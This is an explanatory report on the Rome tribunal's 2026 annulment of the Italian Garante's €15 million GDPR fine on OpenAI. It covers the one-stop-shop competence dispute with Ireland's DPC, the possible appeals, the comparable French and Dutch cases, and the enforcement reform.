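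OpenAI had challenged only the parts of the decision that imposed the fine and the campaign, but the judge annulled the decision without that limit. WSGR, the American law firm that worked on the appeal with OpenAI's Italian lawyers, therefore describes the decision as annulled "in its entirety". Formally, the annulment includes the passage sending the two continuing charges to Ireland. This probably made no practical difference to those charges, because the Garante had already sent the files to Dublin by December 2024.

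Colla said the transfer should have taken place in February 2024, but she did not order the Garante to transfer the rest of the case, and she gave the DPC no instructions.

The judge did not decide the other nine grounds. She expressly left aside how to determine whether a company is offering a service to people in the EU, so the dispute about when the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT is unresolved. She also made no finding on any of the five infringements or on OpenAI's complaint that the €15 million fine was disproportionate.

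Once she had accepted the first ground, she had little choice about this. She cited a 2015 ruling by the full bench of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. Under that ruling, if a court finds that the wrong authority acted, it must stop there, because any further findings would dictate how the right authority should use powers it has not yet exercised. By winning on the first ground, OpenAI defeated the fine entirely but lost the chance of a judgment that it had complied with the law.

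### The reactions

Newman (2026) reported the annulment in *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, on the evening of 18 March. OpenAI welcomed the ruling the next day. The company said in a statement carried by Deep News' *Italian Court Reverses €15 Million Privacy Fine Against ChatGPT Developer OpenAI* that it remained committed to users' privacy and looked forward to helping people, businesses and society in Italy benefit from AI.

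The Garante declined to comment. Christakis explained on the Cross-Border Data Forum that the authority had received the ruling that morning without the reasons, so it could not yet respond or assess whether to appeal. The Garante later replaced the text of decision 755 on its website with a notice in Italian and English saying it had "temporarily removed" the decision because of the judgment.

These first reactions came before anyone outside the court knew why OpenAI had won. Christakis was still asking whether the judge had objected to the size of the fine or to the findings behind it. Colla signed the full judgment on 23 March, and according to PPC Land her reasons became public on 28 May.

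## After the judgment: who can still rule on ChatGPT's launch (March to December 2026)

### Whether the Garante appealed

In Italy, the losing side in a tribunal case over a fine by the Garante can appeal only to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law. By early December 2026 there was no public report that the Garante had appealed, but it may still have done so, since neither side has to announce an appeal. In a notice on its website, the Garante calls the removal of its decision temporary, which is weak evidence that it was leaving open the possibility of an appeal.

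The deadline for challenging the judgment has probably passed. Italy's code of civil procedure gives the loser 60 days from the day the winner formally serves the judgment or, if nobody serves it, six months from publication. The courts' August break adds 31 days to the six months. The longer period legally starts when the judgment reaches the court's registry, which was probably in March. The Garante's notice gives 18 March as the publication date, and Judge Colla signed her reasons on 23 March. The period expired in October if it started on either date. It would expire in late December if it started on 28 May, when the reasons became public.

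If the Garante did appeal in time, a ruling could take years. In July 2026, the Corte di Cassazione (2026) decided an appeal, registered in 2024, over another of the Garante's fines. The court has also reversed an annulment by the Tribunal of Rome before. According to GALA's *Enel vs Garante case*, a legal blog post, in 2024 the tribunal annulled a €26.5 million fine on the energy company Enel Energia because it thought the Garante had missed a 120-day deadline for notifying the charges. The Enel case had nothing to do with Ireland, so it gives little indication of how the Cassation would read the one-stop-shop rules. Even if the Garante won on competence, a court would still have to deal with OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal.

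### What Ireland has done with the files

If the annulment stands, the Garante cannot simply correct its decision and reissue it, and any new decision would normally have to start in Dublin. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court also annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. But that court largely upheld the findings against Amazon and left the same regulator to reassess the case, according to Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum.

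The judge did not order anyone to transfer the file, although ADVANT Nctm wrote in June 2026 that it "merely changes hands" and that the alleged infringements "remain intact". The firm said only that the DPC would "presumably" deal with the infringements, which suggests that its lawyers knew of no Irish inquiry into the launch. Christakis did not mention one in March either, although he described the DPC's other work on AI in some detail. It is therefore unclear what happened to the two charges the Garante sent to Ireland in 2024, or whether the DPC has opened any formal inquiry into OpenAI.

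In 2023 the Spanish, Polish, French and several German authorities were also investigating ChatGPT, and the French authority had received at least five complaints. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from another national authority told Christakis that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear soon. But by March 2026 only the Garante had published a final decision on the launch period.

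The DPC accepted the October 2023 Dutch complaint, which predated OpenAI's Irish establishment. But the conduct behind a complaint may continue after the complaint is made, so this doesn't show whether the DPC would rule on conduct that had already ended.

The DPC's best-known interventions on AI dealt with what companies were doing or planning at the time. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and new technical safeguards. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. These results were arguably worth more to users than a fine years later, but interventions of this kind don't decide whether a launch in 2022 was lawful.

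### The argument that nobody is competent

On 4 June 2026 Christakis and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, published a critique of the judgment on the European Law Blog. In *Establish, Then Escape* they object that the judge explained how Italy lost its competence without showing how Ireland gained any. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country.
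2. The infringements that the Garante punished were over before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland.
3. The Irish establishment therefore gives the DPC no power over those infringements.
4. On the judge's reasoning, the same establishment removes the competence of every other national authority that has not yet reached a final decision.

The result would be a negative conflict of competence, in which each authority has a reason to think the case is not its own. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), which reports the critique at length, describes this as the elimination of enforcement.

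The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing gives Christakis and Monga some support. The definition requires an establishment in the EU, which OpenAI did not have during the launch, so its processing was not yet cross-border in the legal sense, however many countries it reached.

### Testing the argument on the missing notification

The March 2023 bug is the clearest test because OpenAI's deadline for notifying the Garante expired on 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI Ireland came into existence.

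To punish the omission, the DPC would have to find that OpenAI should have written to the Garante on a day when the DPC had no power over what happened in Italy. It would also be punishing a company that had notified the DPC on time. The DPC seems very unlikely to make this a priority.

The failed information campaign is even harder for the DPC to rule on, because it would have to punish OpenAI for not properly obeying another authority's order about publicity in Italian media.

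Ireland's DPC could more plausibly rule on the three remaining charges, which concern the legal basis for training, the privacy information and the age checks. People in Ireland could use ChatGPT too, and Article 55 made the DPC competent for Irish territory just as it made the Garante competent for Italy. Christakis and Monga therefore go too far when they write that Ireland "had no connection to the conduct when it happened". Even if Article 56 does not reach back to the launch, the DPC could still rule on how the launch affected people in Ireland. That case would be narrower than Italy's, but the DPC would answer most of the same legal questions.

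### The best reply to the critics

Under Opinion 8/2019, a pending case passes to the new lead authority, along with the evidence already gathered. On this view, it doesn't matter that the infringement began before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, because the case was still open when OpenAI set one up. It would make little sense to transfer a case to an authority that had no power to decide it.

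The view that a lead authority can never rule on conduct older than the establishment also has a problem. Both sides in Rome accepted that continuing infringements go to Ireland. ChatGPT's false statements about people are one example, and the Garante dated that problem back to the launch. If the DPC could not look at anything before 15 February 2024, it would have to ignore the first fourteen months of an infringement that both sides agree Ireland should judge. The EDPB is unlikely to have meant this, especially as it chose its cut-off partly to reduce the risk of no authority taking charge. Christakis and Monga could answer that a continuing infringement overlaps with the establishment, whereas a missed deadline never does. That difference is real, but neither Article 56 nor the opinion expressly makes jurisdiction depend on it.

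The Tribunale di Roma also recognised an exception for cases that the lead authority decides not to handle. If the DPC formally declined to rule on the launch because it happened too early, the Garante could argue that it was competent again. It might still have time to act. Under Law 689 of 1981, Italy's general law on administrative fines, the right to collect a fine lapses after five years, but a formal notice of charges can restart that period, and the Garante sent its notice in January 2024.

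This depends on the DPC giving a clear answer. If it neither investigates nor declines, the Garante has little leverage, because Article 60 lets it object to an Irish draft decision but not write one. Once a draft exists, objections can have a large effect. In the DPC's case against WhatsApp, according to PPC Land, other authorities objected and the EDPB required a substantially higher fine than the DPC had proposed. Irish inaction could easily produce the vacuum that Christakis and Monga describe, although the law does not make it inevitable.

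### How France and the Netherlands handled similar moves

Two earlier cases involved companies that were moving responsibility for Europeans' data to Ireland.

In January 2019 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million over how it informed Android users and obtained their consent to personalised advertising. Google already had its European headquarters in Dublin and argued that the case belonged to the DPC. The CNIL answered that the Dublin office had no decision-making power over the processing, so it was not a main establishment and the one-stop-shop did not apply. The CNIL adopted its decision on 21 January, the day before Google's Irish company was due to take responsibility for European users' data. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

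Under the Rome court's test, the CNIL finished one day before it would have lost jurisdiction. It never had to argue that it could keep a case about an infringement that had already ended once a lead authority had appeared, so this example doesn't help the Garante. It does show that jurisdiction can depend on a date that the company largely controls.

The Dutch fine on TikTok is much closer to the Italian case. In July 2021 the Dutch authority announced a €750,000 fine because TikTok had given Dutch users, many of them young children, a privacy statement only in English. TikTok had set up its Irish establishment during the investigation. The authority said it could still rule on the privacy statement because that infringement had ended, and it left the other possible infringements to the DPC.

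The Dutch authority had split a case in essentially the same way three years before the Garante did. The Dutch approach was simpler because it relied on the infringement being over and did not require showing that it had happened in a single moment. The Garante would still have lost in Rome with that approach, because it issued its decision after Ireland had become the lead authority.

The DPC's later decision on TikTok gives Christakis and Monga some support. In September 2023 it fined the company €345 million over its handling of children's data, but examined only the period from 31 July to 31 December 2020, which began just after TikTok's Irish company took over. An authority may limit an inquiry for practical reasons, so the dates don't prove that the DPC thought it lacked competence over earlier conduct. But if the DPC limited an OpenAI inquiry in the same way, the inquiry would not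 cover ChatGPT's launch.

### Whether other companies could do the same

Christakis and Monga illustrate the wider risk with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. At the start of 2025, the Italian authority restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek from using Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026). DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. If it opened an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would require that authority and all the others to hand over their cases. If the new lead authority could not rule on conduct that had already ended, no authority could rule on it.

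The EDPB's Opinion 8/2019 requires an establishment to be real and lasting, so a nameplate and a letterbox are not enough. Its Opinion 4/2024 is stricter about where a company takes its decisions. Zallone (2026) summarises the effect in *L'Europa val bene una birra*: if a company's Irish subsidiary does not decide why and how to use the data, and those decisions are made outside the EU, the subsidiary is not a main establishment and the one-stop-shop does not apply. The company has to prove that it has a main establishment, and the authorities can reject its claim. To qualify, DeepSeek would have to move real power over European users' data out of China, which it may be unwilling or unable to do.

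This makes a sham move difficult, but a company can make a real move for tactical reasons. OpenAI took almost eleven months from registering its subsidiary to having it recognised, while the Garante took more than nineteen months from the ban to the fine. A company that starts preparing when an investigation opens could therefore finish well before the decision, and the "month before the fine" in the DeepSeek example may be only the last step of a long process. There is also some doubt about how Opinion 4/2024 applies to a company with only one EU office, since it interprets "main establishment" and Article 56 also mentions a "single establishment".

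Another weakness of the example is that many violations a chatbot provider might commit, such as sending data abroad unlawfully or training on it without a legal basis, continue for as long as the service runs in the same way. A new lead authority could rule on these even if Christakis and Monga are right. A move to Ireland would mainly protect a company from rulings on mistakes it had already corrected or deadlines it had missed. It would also give the company a new regulator, which may appeal to it more.

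A company with no establishment in the EU remains exposed to every national authority. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000, about a hundredth of OpenAI's fine, over its handling of personal data and protection of minors, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. In 2025 it had fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. OpenAI's was therefore not Europe's only fine on a generative AI company, contrary to some summaries of the case. Neither fine contradicts Christakis's narrower claim that OpenAI's was the only final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

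### Who could settle the question

The EU adopted a reform of GDPR enforcement procedure, Regulation 2025/2518, in November 2025, although PPC Land describes it as still under negotiation. The regulation sets time limits for cross-border cases. The lead authority normally has 15 months to submit a draft decision, with extensions for complex cases. These limits would help when an authority never produces a draft, but they apply only from April 2027. The regulation also leaves Articles 55 and 56 of the GDPR unchanged and does not settle which authority is competent over an infringement that ended before the company had an EU establishment.

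The EDPB could do so more quickly. Any national authority can ask it for an opinion on a question of general importance, as France and Sweden did in 2019. A new opinion could state whether "every pending proceeding" covers a case about an infringement that has already ended and, if so, whether the new lead authority may punish that infringement. If the DPC and the Garante openly disagreed about which of them was competent, the EDPB might also be able to settle it with a binding decision.

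Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of Article 56. *Establish, Then Escape* argues that the question is open enough to refer to that court. Judge Colla could have referred it but didn't have to, since the parties could still appeal. The Court of Cassation, as a court of last resort, generally must refer any question of EU law it needs to answer, unless the answer is obvious or the Court of Justice has already given it. Without an Italian appeal, the question would have to reach the Court of Justice through another company's case.

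Ordinary courts can still examine the launch. Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue a company in the country where they live, and Article 82 lets them claim compensation for harm caused by an infringement. The one-stop-shop, which divides work between regulators, does not apply to these claims. An Italian court could therefore decide whether OpenAI used someone's data unlawfully in 2022, whatever the Garante or the DPC does. To win compensation, the claimant would have to prove actual harm, which is difficult for someone whose name was in a vast collection of web pages. A civil court also could not reinstate the €15 million fine.
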